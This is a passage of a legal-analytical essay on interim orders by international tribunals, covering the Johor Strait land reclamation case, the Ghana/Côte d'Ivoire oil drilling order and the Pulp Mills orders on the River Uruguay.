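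Lowe was right about the phrase, but Article 206 requires a state to assess the potential effects of its planned activities if it has reasonable grounds to believe that they may cause substantial pollution or significant and harmful changes to the marine environment. A study of a shared strait is incomplete if it leaves out the neighbour's side, whatever the study is called. Malaysia's agent, Ahmad Fuzi Abdul Razak, argued that Singapore would surely have shown the judges a proper assessment if it had one.

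Michael Reisman, also for Singapore, insisted that the burden of proof lay on Malaysia. ITLOS did not reverse the burden or grant the suspension Malaysia wanted. But the missing assessment still counted against Singapore, because ITLOS would not treat Malaysia's weak evidence as a reason to assume that the works were safe. This approach is sensible because, if uncertainty always favoured the state doing the work, that state would be better off in court if it had never studied the effects on its neighbour.

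"Cannot be excluded" is a very low standard, and almost any large coastal project would meet it. It is easier to defend as a reason for ordering a study than for stopping work. Lowe had warned that suspending the works over a past failure to assess them would amount to "provisional punishment". ITLOS avoided this problem by ordering the two states to have the missing assessment done.

### How the hearing produced the remedy

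By the time of the hearing, both governments had accepted a joint study. Malaysia had proposed a study of long-term changes to the seabed on 22 August, and Singapore had agreed in a note on 2 September. In the same note, Singapore said it would consider suspending some of the works if Malaysia produced compelling evidence of a specific and unlawful harm. But Malaysia would not negotiate unless the works stopped, a condition Singapore rejected.

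On 27 September, the last day of the hearing, Razak said Malaysia would accept Singapore's assurances about information, comments and negotiations if ITLOS formally recorded them. He kept the request for suspension in his final submissions, but said Malaysia's concerns would be "significantly reduced" if Singapore promised not to fill a part of the Tekong site called Area D. He also repeated the proposal for a joint study, this time adding a small panel of international experts.

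Singapore's development minister, Mah Bow Tan, described Area D as a dumping ground behind steel sheet piles (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Transcript of Press Conference by Foreign Minister Prof S Jayakumar*, 2003). Singapore used it for soft soil and clay from the reclamation and from railway and sewer tunnels on the main island. It planned, by around 2008, to fill the area with sand and replace the steel with a revetment, a sloping stone wall that would fix the final shape of the new land.

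Koh asked for a written copy of Razak's statement and an hour to study it. When he returned, he accepted the joint study and promised that Singapore would take "no irreversible action" to build the revetment until the study was complete, which should be within a year.

This was less than Malaysia had asked for. Singapore could go on filling Area D and had only promised not to make its edge permanent. Mah said afterwards that a promise to stop filling would have disrupted the reclamation and the construction on the main island that used the dump.

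The promise also required little of Singapore, which had not planned to finish the wall for another five years. The British undertakings in the MOX Plant case had likewise mostly restated existing plans. But Malaysia had accused Singapore of speeding up the works to present the arbitrators with a finished project. The undertaking at least ruled out building the wall early, and Koh also assured the judges that Singapore was not accelerating the works.

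ITLOS recorded these promises in paragraphs 76 to 90 of its order.

### What ITLOS ordered

ITLOS issued the order unanimously on 8 October 2003. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Case concerning Land Reclamation by Singapore* (2005) reproduces the measures in full. Malaysia and Singapore had to cooperate and begin consultations "forthwith" in order to:

- set up a group of independent experts, who would determine the effects of the reclamation within one year and propose measures against any harm;
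- obtain an interim report from the experts on the filling of Area D "as soon as possible";
- exchange information regularly and assess the risks or effects of the works;
- carry out the commitments recorded in the order, and try to agree quickly on any temporary measures needed for Area D, including suspending or adjusting the work.

ITLOS separately directed Singapore not to conduct its reclamation in ways that might irreparably prejudice Malaysia's rights or seriously harm the marine environment. Singapore had to take particular account of the experts' reports. ITLOS said in its press release, *Order in the Case concerning Land Reclamation by Singapore* (2003), that "prudence and caution" required the two states to set up ways of sharing information and assessing the reclamation's effects.

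The order made carrying out Singapore's commitments one of the prescribed measures, so breaking them would also have breached the order. This gave them more force than the British promises, which ITLOS had only placed on record.

The provision on temporary measures dealt with a gap in Singapore's undertaking. Even without a stone wall, Singapore could have put so much material into Area D that changing its shape became impractical. ITLOS therefore told the two states to consult on how to keep the filling from undermining the commitments. But it required them only to seek an agreement and did not say what would happen if they failed to reach one.

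The direction to avoid serious harm was as general as the tuna measures that Judge Eiriksson had criticised as too vague to be binding. The experts' reports could make the direction more specific by identifying which effects mattered. Until the reports arrived, Singapore largely had to judge for itself whether its works were safe.

S. Jayakumar, Singapore's foreign minister, said that the order did "no more than reflect the assurances given by Singapore". This is partly fair, since Singapore had offered most of what ITLOS ordered. However, the study the governments had discussed in August concerned only the seabed, while the order covered all the effects of the reclamation, called for remedies and set a deadline. Under the order, Malaysia could also no longer insist that the works stop before it took part.

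### The experts and what they found

Each government appointed two professors of coastal engineering. Malaysia chose Roger Falconer and Christopher Fleming, both from the United Kingdom, and Singapore chose Kees d'Angremond from the Netherlands and William Kamphuis from Canada. Falconer and d'Angremond co-chaired the group.

The experts were independent in only a limited sense. Falconer had attended the hearing as Malaysia's technical expert, and d'Angremond as an adviser to Singapore. ITLOS also provided no way to break a tie, so an even split among the four experts would have left the arbitrators with the original scientific dispute.

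The two governments jointly hired DHI Water & Environment, a Danish consulting company, to do the detailed studies. The work cost S$8 million, according to the *Transcript of Press Conference by Professor Tommy Koh* (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2005). Because the governments had agreed to fund it jointly, Malaysia helped pay for an assessment that it had argued Singapore should have made before starting.

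The governments also agreed to suspend the arbitration until the experts had finished, according to *Remarks In Parliament By Singapore Foreign Minister George Yeo* (2005). Singapore's works continued.

The study ran late. ITLOS had wanted the interim report on Area D quickly because Malaysia was most worried about the filling there. The governments sent it to ITLOS and the arbitrators on 24 September 2004, only two weeks before the final report was due and too late to guide most of the year's work. The arbitrators extended the final deadline by a month, and the experts delivered their report on 5 November, almost 13 months after the order.

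The report was unanimous. Yeo said the experts had identified 57 impacts, none of them major. They classed 40 as "slight", meaning that the effects appeared in mathematical models but would probably be undetectable in the strait. The other 17 were "minor" to "moderate". The experts made seven recommendations for reducing the impacts, and both governments accepted them.

Singapore said the findings confirmed that its works were safe. Akmalhisham, Sharifah Munirah and Sharifah Mastura (2015), in *The Judgment of International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS)*, instead read the report as confirming Malaysia's complaints about pollution and narrower shipping lanes, and conclude that Malaysia's request had a very strong basis. Both accounts come from participants in the dispute, since Sharifah Mastura was Malaysia's principal expert at the hearing.

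The two readings can be reconciled, because the works had effects worth correcting, as Malaysia said, but had not caused the serious damage that Singapore denied. A suspension would have delayed a large project for more than a year to prevent harm that turned out to be moderate at most. Refusing Malaysia's request outright might have left it with no agreed way to find and correct the 17 larger effects.

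### The settlement of April 2005

The governments negotiated for two days in December 2004 and again in January 2005 in The Hague, where they were due to appear before the arbitrators on 10 January. They reached a provisional agreement on 9 January. Koh and Lin say the upcoming appearance put useful pressure on both delegations. The two agents signed the final settlement on 26 April.

| Concern | What the governments agreed |
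|---|---|
| Faster currents near Area D | Singapore would cut a "bite" out of the planned eastern shore, keep it dredged to 12 metres, and add a "nose" of new land elsewhere to make up for the loss |
| Disturbed currents at Changi Finger, a narrow outcrop on the main island | Singapore would round it off |
| Waves reflecting off the steel barrier | Singapore would replace the barrier with the stone wall within 70 months, if it had the resources |
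| Erosion around Malaysian jetties | Singapore would pay S$300,000 for protection at Tanjung Belungkor, and Malaysia would pay for Pularek |
| Losses to Malaysian fishermen | Singapore would pay 374,400 ringgit (about S$162,300) |
| Future effects on the strait | An existing joint committee would monitor water quality, ecology and the shape of the seabed |

The payment to fishermen was enough to give 72 people 5,200 ringgit each. The two sides had calculated it from lost catches and the extra cost of running boats in faster currents until Singapore finished the "bite". Cheong Koon Hean, Singapore's liaison with the experts, said the evidence on fishing was inconclusive because it came from a single trial run. Singapore paid anyway as part of the overall bargain.

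The settlement left the boundary dispute at Point 20 to later negotiations. On 1 September 2005, at the governments' joint request, the arbitrators adopted the rest as an award on agreed terms, a binding decision whose content the parties write themselves. No tribunal ruled on whether Singapore had broken UNCLOS.

### Why it worked

The Johor order was more specific than the MOX order, which left the science in dispute and did not say who should examine the evidence or by when. *International Law and the Peaceful Resolution of Disputes*, an article in the Asian Journal of International Law, uses the Johor case to argue that fact-finding does more to settle disputes than lawyers recognize, because talks often stall when the parties cannot agree on the facts.

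The report was hard to reject because the experts were unanimous. Their links to the governments may even have helped, because each government received the findings from two people it had chosen. Cheong said that neither government agreed with every part of the study, but that they treated the recommendations as a package.

The project also suited this kind of remedy because land reclamation proceeds in stages, and engineers can change the later ones. The most important recommendation concerned the edge of Area D, which Singapore had promised not to make permanent. Yeo said that Singapore found the change easy to accept because it had not yet finalised the detailed design there. A year-long study would have been much less useful to Ireland, whose main objection was to plutonium first entering the MOX plant. The judges in the tuna case would also have learned little from a year-long study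 of a stock that takes decades to recover.

Accepting the findings also cost Singapore fairly little. Its two cash payments came to about S$462,000, less than 6% of the cost of the study, although it also had to pay for the dredging and the new shoreline. Yeo said the payments were very small compared with the cost of a full arbitration. If the experts had told Singapore to abandon Area D, its government might have continued to contest the case.

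Politics also helped. Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, left office three weeks after the order, and relations between the countries improved while the experts were working. Koh and Lin think a friendly settlement would not have been certain if he had stayed. It is therefore hard to say how much of the success was due to ITLOS, although the study gave the new government a respectable reason to drop a claim its predecessor had made.

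A sand shortage may have made Singapore more patient. Indonesia, its main supplier, had banned sand exports to it in 2003, and American diplomats expected the reclamation to resume only slowly after the settlement, according to a cable published in Scoop's *Cablegate*. In October 2003, however, Mah had said the works were on schedule.

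## The Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire order, which stopped only new drilling

In the Johor Strait case, Singapore's works continued while experts studied them. In 2015, the special chamber in the dispute between Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire also faced a large, half-built project, but it ordered part of the work to stop. Disputed science mattered less than in the tuna, MOX and Johor cases, because Côte d'Ivoire mainly complained that Ghana was infringing its sovereign rights over the seabed and argued environmental harm second. But the chamber explicitly compared the harm of letting the activity continue with the harm of stopping it, which ITLOS had not done in the tuna order.

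### The boundary and the TEN oil project

Ghana lies immediately east of Côte d'Ivoire on the Gulf of Guinea. Ghana said their sea boundary followed an equidistance line, on which every point is equally far from the two coasts. Côte d'Ivoire claimed a line further east. Within 200 nautical miles of the coast, the area between the two lines covered about 30,000 square kilometres, according to Côte d'Ivoire's *Request for the Prescription of Provisional Measures* (2015).

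The most advanced oil project in that area was TEN, named after the Tweneboa, Enyenra and Ntomme fields. The oil company Tullow ran it under a Ghanaian licence. Ghana approved the development plan in May 2013, and Tullow expected the first oil in mid-2016. By early 2015 it had drilled 10 of the 24 production wells it planned. Jubilee, an older field that Tullow also ran, lay on Ghana's side of both lines.

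Ghana (2015) argued in its written statement that both countries had respected the equidistance line for more than forty years. It quoted a 1970 decree in which the Ivorian president, Félix Houphouët-Boigny, described the eastern edge of an oil concession as "the border line separating the Ivory Coast from Ghana". It said Côte d'Ivoire first signalled a change of position in February 2009 and then proposed three different boundaries in less than three years. Côte d'Ivoire said it had raised the question of the boundary in 1988 and had repeatedly opposed oil activity in the disputed area.

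When Ghana began arbitration in September 2014, its justice minister said that oil companies could keep operating during the proceedings, which might take three years. In February 2015, after the two governments had moved the case to the special chamber, Côte d'Ivoire asked the chamber to suspend all oil exploration and exploitation in the disputed area and to ban new permits. Côte d'Ivoire did not expect a judgment before the second half of 2017.

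### Why compensation would not be enough

Under UNCLOS, a coastal state has exclusive rights to explore and exploit its continental shelf (the seabed and subsoil off its coast) and to authorise drilling there. Côte d'Ivoire argued that if the area turned out to be its own, Ghana would have taken away its choice of whether, when and how to drill, and with which companies.

Ghana answered that money could compensate for any loss. Its companies recorded how much oil they produced, so it could pay for the oil later. It also pointed out that Côte d'Ivoire wanted to drill in the area itself rather than keep it pristine.

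The chamber accepted Ghana's answer for lost revenue (para. 88) but not for changes to the seabed. It said in paragraphs 89 to 91 that prejudice could be irreparable where an activity significantly and permanently changed the physical character of the disputed area. No payment could restore the seabed and subsoil to their earlier state, so drilling might irreversibly affect Côte d'Ivoire's rights if it won any part of the area.

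The order fits two earlier decisions, as the law professor Nigel Bankes points out, although the chamber cited neither. In 1976 the ICJ refused Greece's request to halt Turkish seismic surveys in the Aegean, partly because such surveys, which map rock with sound waves, posed no risk of physical damage to the seabed. In 2007 the arbitrators in a boundary case between Guyana and Suriname similarly distinguished seismic surveys from activities that permanently change the seabed. Bankes (2015), in *ITLOS Special Chamber Prescribes Provisional Measures with Respect to Oil and Gas*, nevertheless doubts that every new well causes irreparable harm. If a company has already drilled into a rock structure and found oil, a second well there may add little damage.

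His doubt is reasonable, especially since both states wanted the oil. Côte d'Ivoire made the more practical argument that bad drilling can leave oil permanently out of reach. It alleged that Tullow had developed Jubilee too hastily and was repeating its mistakes at TEN. Ghana rejected these criticisms of its companies, and the chamber relied on the physical change itself.

The chamber also treated information as something Côte d'Ivoire could lose permanently. Surveys and wells reveal how much oil a field holds and how easily a company could extract it. Côte d'Ivoire argued that once oil companies have this knowledge, the state negotiates from a weaker position, and that "bargaining power cannot regenerate on its own".

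The Aegean order weighed against this argument, because the ICJ had thought that a breach of Greece's exclusive right to such information might be remedied later. Côte d'Ivoire replied that Turkey had carried out its surveys without private oil companies, so Greece could still have negotiated with companies that knew nothing about its seabed.

Ghana promised to record the information and hand it over if the chamber ordered it to at the end of the case. The chamber placed the promise on record but did not consider it sufficient. In paragraphs 94 and 95, it found that exclusive access to information about the resources was plausibly one of a coastal state's rights, and that acquiring and using the information risked irreversible prejudice. That seems right, since the companies would still know the information after Côte d'Ivoire received it.

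### Why work on existing wells continued

This reasoning could have justified stopping all activity, because the work already under way at TEN also affected the seabed. Ghana therefore concentrated on the harm a suspension would cause. It cited Tullow's estimate that a suspension would add $1 billion to $2 billion in costs, not counting any effect on financing. The drilling rig and related services alone cost more than $1.25 million a day. Ghana also said that partly built equipment might deteriorate until it was unusable, and that some of the wells might flood and damage the marine environment.

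According to ITLOS's summary of the order, the chamber accepted the substance of this argument in paragraphs 99 to 101. It found that suspending work where drilling had already occurred risked "considerable financial loss" and could seriously endanger the sea by letting equipment deteriorate. Suspension would also prejudice the rights Ghana claimed and place an undue burden on the country. The chamber gave no figure of its own for the loss. In paragraph 102, it concluded that a ban on new drilling was the appropriate way to preserve Côte d'Ivoire's rights.

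The environmental argument therefore ended up helping Ghana. The chamber had found too little evidence that the oil work posed an imminent risk of serious harm, but it accepted that stopping the work could cause harm. It required less evidence from Ghana than from Côte d'Ivoire. One can defend this on the ground that the state asking for a restraint has to justify it, but it meant that an uncertain danger counted for more when Ghana raised it.

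The chamber unanimously prescribed five measures. Two were environmental, requiring Ghana to monitor its work and both states to prevent serious harm to the sea. Ghana also had to take all necessary steps to prevent new drilling in the disputed area by itself or anyone under its control, and to stop anyone from using unpublished information from exploration there to Côte d'Ivoire's detriment. Finally, both states had to cooperate and avoid any unilateral action that might aggravate the dispute.

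The measure on information was weaker than the reasoning behind it. Bankes notes that it restricted the use of information but not its collection, so Ghana could keep authorising seismic surveys. It also covered only information from exploration, not production. Côte d'Ivoire would have found it hard to enforce, because a company that knows a field is poor can offer less for it without explaining why.

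The chamber did not ban new permits either. After the order, Ghana's government said it could still grant new concessions, MyJoyOnline reported. But a company that received one could not drill in the disputed area until the case was over.

### Comparing the cost of two possible mistakes

The chamber did not use a formula, but one from American injunction law helps to explain why a narrower restraint can succeed where a broad one fails. In 1978 the legal scholar John Leubsdorf proposed that a court ruling before trial should try to minimise the irreparable harm that a mistaken ruling would cause. Judge Richard Posner expressed a version of this idea as algebra in 1986. Under the Leubsdorf-Posner rule, a court should restrain the respondent if:

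P × H(applicant) > (1 − P) × H(respondent)

P is the chance that the applicant will win the case. H(applicant) is the irreparable harm the applicant will suffer if the court refuses the restraint and the applicant then wins. H(respondent) is the irreparable harm the respondent will suffer if the court restrains it and it then wins. Each side of the inequality multiplies the chance of one mistake by the harm that mistake would cause. Harm that a later payment could repair does not count.

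Suppose that Côte d'Ivoire had a 30% chance of winning. The harms in this table are also invented, in arbitrary units.

| Invented example | Stop all activity | Stop new drilling only |
|---|---|---|
| H(applicant) | 500 | 300 |
| H(respondent) | 1,500 | 100 |
| P × H(applicant) | 0.3 × 500 = 150 | 0.3 × 300 = 90 |
| (1 − P) × H(respondent) | 0.7 × 1,500 = 1,050 | 0.7 × 100 = 70 |
| Result | Refuse | Restrain |
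| P must exceed | 75% | 25% |

In this example, a ban on new drilling prevents 300 of the 500 units of harm to Côte d'Ivoire, because new wells would cause most of the remaining permanent change. It causes Ghana only 100 units of harm, because Ghana can drill those wells later if it wins. Extending the ban to existing work would prevent the other 200 units of harm to Côte d'Ivoire but would cause Ghana another 1,400.

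The answer depends heavily on P, Côte d'Ivoire's chance of winning. If P were 20% instead of 30%, the comparison for new drilling would be 60 against 80, and even the narrower ban would fail. The chamber did not estimate P. It asked only whether Côte d'Ivoire's claimed rights were plausible, a much lower standard than being likely to win.

Thomas Mensah, who had presided over the tuna case, sat in this one as Ghana's appointee. In *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Mensah* (2015), he wrote that he did not think Côte d'Ivoire's claim had serious prospects of success, but he agreed that it was plausible and supported all the measures. He reasoned that a tribunal must protect whatever rights either side may turn out to have, and must weigh them against each other when they conflict. He thought a ban limited to new drilling did this.

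Mensah thus weighed the harms but not each side's chances of winning. A supporter of the formula would object that a weak claim should justify less restraint than a strong one. But if judges estimated those chances after a two-day hearing, they might seem to have decided the boundary already. They would also need a way to compare financial harm with permanent changes to the seabed, which the formula does not provide.

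The chamber treated the two states' financial losses unevenly. It considered Côte d'Ivoire's lost revenue repairable, but counted Ghana's financial loss as a reason not to suspend the work. One possible justification is that Côte d'Ivoire could claim the oil money from Ghana if it won, whereas Article 290 does not make an unsuccessful applicant pay for the damage that a suspension causes. National courts often require the applicant to promise such compensation before they grant an injunction.

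### What happened to the project

The order did little to delay TEN's first oil. Tullow Oil announced afterwards that the project was more than 55% complete and that it had already drilled all ten wells it expected to use when production began. The field produced first oil in August 2016, close to the original schedule.

The fullest account of the order's effects comes from the judgment in an English lawsuit over a drilling rig, *Seadrill Ghana Operations Limited v Tullow Ghana Limited* (Teare, 2018). On the day of the order, a senior manager at Tullow wrote that it was "business as usual". Ghana sent Tullow the order on 4 May 2015 and confirmed on 11 June that Tullow could finish drilling wells it had started and prepare drilled wells for production. Tullow removed only one well, EN10, from its rig schedule because of the order.

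The same manager later testified that the order had materially affected Tullow's plans to drill and complete as many as 24 wells. The two statements are compatible because Tullow had enough unfinished wells to keep its rig busy at TEN until 1 October 2016, when the ban left it with no more drilling to do there. Modern Ghana's *…As Côte d'Ivoire fails to Halt Next Project* had reported that Tullow expected to start at 24,000 barrels a day and reach nearly 80,000 in 2017 by drilling additional wells. The ban therefore hindered expanding production more than starting it.

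Tullow then tried to use the order to get out of an expensive rig contract. It was paying Seadrill about $600,000 a day, while the market rate had fallen to between $150,000 and $200,000 by the end of 2016. It ended the contract that December, arguing that a government ban on drilling had left the rig without work. Teare's judgment quotes an internal email in which a Tullow executive asked whether the company could use the order for this purpose "with a bit of manipulation".

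Teare ruled against Tullow. Before the order, Tullow had been planning to move the rig to undisputed waters in late 2016, but Ghana had not approved the drilling there after equipment failed at Jubilee. The ban was therefore not the only effective cause, and Tullow could also have found other work for the rig, according to the Judiciary of England and Wales' official summary, *Seadrill Ghana Operations Limited v Tullow Ghana Limited* (2018). The court ordered Tullow to pay about $254 million, as CMS Law-Now's *Oil gas drilling down into termination for force majeure* (2018) reported. The case is a reason to be careful with companies' claims about what an interim order costs them, including the estimate Ghana presented to the chamber.

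On 23 September 2017, the chamber drew an equidistance boundary that left TEN in Ghana's waters. It also found that Ghana had not breached the 2015 order. RTÉ reported that the ruling allowed Tullow to resume drilling. For almost 29 months, the order had kept Ghana from drilling new wells in what turned out to be its own waters.

But the oil was still there, and the delay may have cost less than its length suggests. Oil prices had collapsed in 2014, and by 2016 Tullow's managers saw good financial reasons to postpone drilling even in the Jubilee area, which the order did not cover.

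### Whether the order favoured whoever drilled first

A state that expects a request for provisional measures could read the 2015 order as a reason to start as many wells as possible, because work on wells drilled before the ruling could continue while planned wells would have to wait. Côte d'Ivoire had warned of this in its request, accusing Ghana of trying to create a *fait accompli*. It said Ghana had awarded seven of its nine oil blocks in the disputed area in 2013 and 2014.

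Ghana's best answer was that the drilling was based on decades of settled practice. If a tribunal stopped it, any coastal state could shut down its neighbour's oil industry by announcing a new boundary. Mensah wrote that Ghana had argued cogently that its activities were not new. He read the order as recognising that they were reasonable, and as taking account of Ghana's claim that Côte d'Ivoire had long known of them and acquiesced. But the reasons in the ITLOS summary concern the consequences of stopping the drilling, not whether Ghana had been entitled to begin it.

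The history also helped Ghana less than Mensah's opinion suggests. In 2017 the chamber held that Ghana had not proved a tacit agreement on the boundary, and that Côte d'Ivoire's past conduct did not prevent it from disputing the line. Mensah (2017), in *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Mensah*, agreed on both points but still thought Ghana had a plausible reason to believe that Côte d'Ivoire accepted the line.

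The timing of the investment strengthens the objection. According to Ghana's own statement, Tullow and its partners had spent $630 million on TEN by September 2011, when Côte d'Ivoire first objected to the oil companies. By March 2015 they had spent about $3 billion, roughly four-fifths of it after Côte d'Ivoire objected. For most of that period, Côte d'Ivoire could not have taken the boundary dispute to a binding procedure under UNCLOS, because Ghana had opted out of such procedures in December 2009. Ghana withdrew its opt-out only in September 2014, three days after it began the arbitration.

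In the MOX Plant case, Mensah had said that the United Kingdom would bear the risk if the operator went ahead before the arbitrators ruled. A tribunal could apply the same idea to oil by giving less weight to losses on work that a state began after a formal objection. This would reduce the incentive to hurry, but not the danger from deteriorating equipment, since a half-finished well can pollute the sea no matter who was to blame for starting it.

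Bankes makes the opposite criticism. He thinks the order probably gave Côte d'Ivoire much more bargaining power, because a company that had found oil but needed more wells to measure the field would press Ghana to obtain Côte d'Ivoire's consent. Ghana would also have its own economic reasons to seek it. He asks whether the order simply preserved Côte d'Ivoire's rights or gave it a new advantage.

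The two criticisms concern different parts of the disputed area. TEN already had the wells it needed to begin production, so the order protected much of what Tullow had built. Ghana's other eight blocks were still being explored, with twelve wells between them, and companies there could not drill more wells to assess their discoveries.

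## The Pulp Mills orders, which refused to halt construction

In the Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire case, the special chamber banned new drilling because no payment could restore a drilled seabed. Nine years earlier, the ICJ had rejected a related argument from Argentina, which said that once Uruguay had built two pulp mills on the river the two countries share, a judgment would come too late to affect the mills' location. The court replied that it might still order Uruguay to dismantle them.

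### The mills and the duty to consult

The River Uruguay forms part of the border between Argentina and Uruguay. In 1975 the two countries signed the Statute of the River Uruguay, a treaty that set up a joint commission to manage the river. A state that plans works which might affect navigation, the river's flow or its water quality must first inform the commission. If the works could cause significant damage, the state must send the plans to its neighbour, which has 180 days to respond. If the neighbour objects, the two governments have another 180 days to negotiate, and then either can go to the ICJ.

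*Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), the International Court of Justice's final judgment in the case, recounts how the dispute developed. The Spanish company ENCE planned one mill near the Uruguayan town of Fray Bentos, and the Finnish company Botnia planned another, Orion, a few kilometres downstream. Uruguay gave ENCE its initial environmental authorisation in October 2003 and sent Argentina the environmental assessment 18 days later. It authorised Orion in February 2005. That August, Uruguay approved Orion's chimney and foundations, and a joint group of officials and experts began meeting to resolve the dispute. The group met twelve times without reaching agreement.

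In March 2006 Uruguay's president asked both companies to pause. ENCE stopped for 90 days and Botnia for ten. Argentina sued on 4 May.

### Argentina's case for stopping the work

Argentina's main legal argument was that the 1975 treaty prohibited construction until Argentina agreed to it or the court ruled. According to the International Court of Justice's order on Argentina's request, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2006), Argentina said that its right to the treaty procedure would become "purely theoretical" if building continued. Consultation about where to put a mill has to take place before the mill is built.

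Argentina also feared for the river, calling the site "the worst imaginable" and saying that 90% of the fish production in that stretch came from areas the mills would affect. The companies had applied for loans from the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's private investment arm. Argentina pointed out that an independent study for the IFC had found many serious questions still open in April 2006. It argued that the court could easily suspend the works because they were at an early stage.

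Uruguay's reply relied on the distinction between building the mills and operating them. It said that monitoring had found no pollution from the construction, that the mills would use the cleanest modern technology, and that they still needed several permits before they could open. If the facts changed, Argentina could make a new request. Uruguay denied that the treaty gave either country a veto. It also said that, because the decision to build was its own, it would bear the risk of having to dismantle the mills if it lost.

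### Why the court refused

On 13 July 2006 the ICJ refused the request by 14 votes to 1. It first considered the consultation duties (paragraphs 70 and 71). It did not decide whether Uruguay had broken them or whether the treaty prohibited construction in the meantime, because it was "not at present convinced" that it would be unable to remedy such breaches in its final judgment, though it did not specify a remedy.

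Two judges who voted with the majority were unhappy with this reasoning, according to the International Court of Justice's summary of their opinions. Mohamed Bennouna thought the court should have considered whether the treaty appeared to prohibit construction, because an order to stop would follow almost automatically if it did. Ronny Abraham thought the court should never restrain a state without first checking that the applicant's claim had some apparent merit. The court adopted a version of his idea three years later, as the plausibility test.

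In paragraphs 73 to 75, the court found nothing to show that authorising or building the mills threatened irreparable damage to the river. Argentina had not shown that pollution from the finished mills would cause such damage either. In any case, the court did not consider any threat from pollution imminent, since Orion would not open before August 2007 or ENCE's mill before June 2008.

The finding on imminence is hard to reconcile with paragraph 62, where the court had described urgency as a need to prevent irreparable prejudice before it could give its decision, because both mills were likely to open before judgment. The court's position makes more sense if Argentina could ask again closer to the opening, which paragraph 86 expressly allowed. But this put Argentina in an awkward position, because there was no pollution to stop during construction, and by the time pollution was close, a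 suspension would idle a nearly finished factory. The procedural history in the 2010 judgment records no second request from Argentina, so the court never had to decide whether to delay Orion's start-up.

Argentina had also asked for an order that Uruguay cooperate in good faith. The court refused this too, noting Uruguay's promise to comply with the treaty and its offer of continuous joint monitoring. It stressed that both countries needed to use the treaty's consultation procedures, but did not make this a binding measure.

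Raúl Emilio Vinuesa, Argentina's appointee, cast the only vote against. He thought the 1975 treaty already expressed the precautionary principle, and he would have suspended construction until Uruguay told the court it had met its treaty obligations. This would have been a much shorter halt than Argentina wanted, since a full round of notification and negotiation takes about a year on the treaty's timetable.

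### Building at one's own risk

In paragraph 78 the court said that by going ahead Uruguay "necessarily bears all risks relating to any finding on the merits". It said the mills would not be a *fait accompli*, because a court could still find that a state must modify or dismantle unlawful works. It took this point from its 1991 order in the Great Belt case, where Finland had tried to stop Denmark from building a bridge that would block the passage of tall drilling rigs. The court never had to decide whether to order such changes to the bridge, because the two governments settled in 1992 and Denmark finished it.

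The statement puts a financial risk on the builder. Uruguay could not later claim that the refusal had approved its project, or complain that it had spent money in reliance on the refusal. Thomas Mensah had made a similar point about the United Kingdom in the MOX Plant case. An applicant benefits if the risk of having to dismantle the project leads the builder to slow down or change its plans.

It is hard to tell whether the risk of a later demolition order influenced anyone. ENCE announced on 21 September 2006, ten weeks after the order, that it would not build at the planned site, but the judgment does not give the company's reasons. Botnia kept building its Orion mill, and the IFC decided to support the project. Presumably neither expected a court to order the mill's demolition.

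The statement does not shift the environmental risk. If a mill damages a fishery for two years before judgment, the state that allowed it may have to pay, but the people who fish there have still lost the fish. The rule therefore works best where only the builder's money is at stake. It offers much less protection against irreparable harm, which provisional measures exist to prevent. The court could rely on it in 2006 only because it had already found that Argentina had not shown such harm.

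### Uruguay's request over the road blockades

Four months after the refusal, Uruguay asked the court for provisional measures. From 20 November 2006, groups of Argentine citizens who opposed the Orion mill blocked the road to the Fray Bentos bridge, which according to Uruguay normally carried 91% of its exports to Argentina. They planned to stay for at least three months, through the summer tourist season. Uruguay accused the Argentine government of letting the protesters force the halt to construction that the court had refused to order.

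Uruguay asked the court to order Argentina to take reasonable steps to end the roadblocks and not to aggravate the dispute. Argentina answered that the roadblocks were sporadic and local, that they had nothing to do with the 1975 treaty, and that a tribunal of the South American trade bloc Mercosur had already ruled on earlier ones.

The International Court of Justice's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2007) records another refusal by 14 votes to 1, on 23 January 2007. This time the dissenter was Santiago Torres Bernárdez, Uruguay's appointee. The court accepted that Uruguay's claimed right to go on building was at stake in the case, so an order could in principle protect it. But construction had "progressed significantly" despite the blockades, and Argentina itself put the Orion mill at 70% complete. The blockades were not stopping the mill, and any harm they did to Uruguay's economy fell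 outside the case.

The court also declined to order Argentina not to aggravate the dispute. It had given such orders only alongside other measures, and it would not give one on its own. Thomas Buergenthal agreed with the result but objected to this part of the reasoning. In his declaration he argued that the court has a separate power to stop one party from coercing the other while a case is pending, even if the coercion does not threaten irreparable harm to the rights in dispute.

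Buergenthal's view has a practical advantage. Under the majority's approach, a state could put heavy economic pressure on its opponent during a case, and the court would not step in unless the pressure was about to succeed. But a free-standing power to prevent aggravation would let the court regulate disputes outside its jurisdiction, as those over roads and trade were here.

The two refusals were consistent, because each state complained of economic damage but failed to show that the other's conduct was about to destroy a right under the 1975 treaty.

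### What the 2010 judgment showed about the refusal

Orion began operating on 9 November 2007. *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (Payne, 2010) describes it as one of the largest pulp mills in the world. It had been running for more than 29 months when the court gave judgment on 20 April 2010.

The court found, by 13 votes to 1, that Uruguay had breached its duties to inform, notify and negotiate. Uruguay should not have authorised construction until its talks with Argentina ended. But the court rejected Argentina's view that this prohibition continued until judgment. After the talks failed on 3 February 2006, Uruguay was free to build "at its own risk".

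This supports the result of the 2006 order. When Argentina filed its request in May, Uruguay was already entitled to build, so the suspension Argentina wanted would have stopped lawful work for almost four years.

The court's confidence that it could later remedy a procedural breach looks weaker. The only remedy Argentina received was a declaration, four years later, that Uruguay had broken the rules, which did not give Argentina its say over the site. In the same judgment, the court explained that the consultation procedure would be pointless if a state could authorise a project before consultation ended.

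Even if Argentina had lost that chance before it sued, an order in July 2006 could have provided a substitute. During the pause that Vinuesa proposed, the two countries could have held the consultation that Uruguay had skipped, while most of Orion was still unbuilt.

On pollution, the court found by 11 votes to 3 that Uruguay had not breached its duties. Argentina pointed to an algal bloom in February 2009, malformed rotifers (microscopic animals), clams that had lost fat, and one fish with raised dioxin levels. The court saw no clear evidence linking the mill to any of these effects on wildlife, and it found "no conclusive evidence" that the discharges had harmed the river. These findings are consistent with its earlier doubts about irreparable damage. They do not establish that the mill was harmless, because Argentina had to prove its case and had little more than a year of data from the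 working plant when the bloom occurred.

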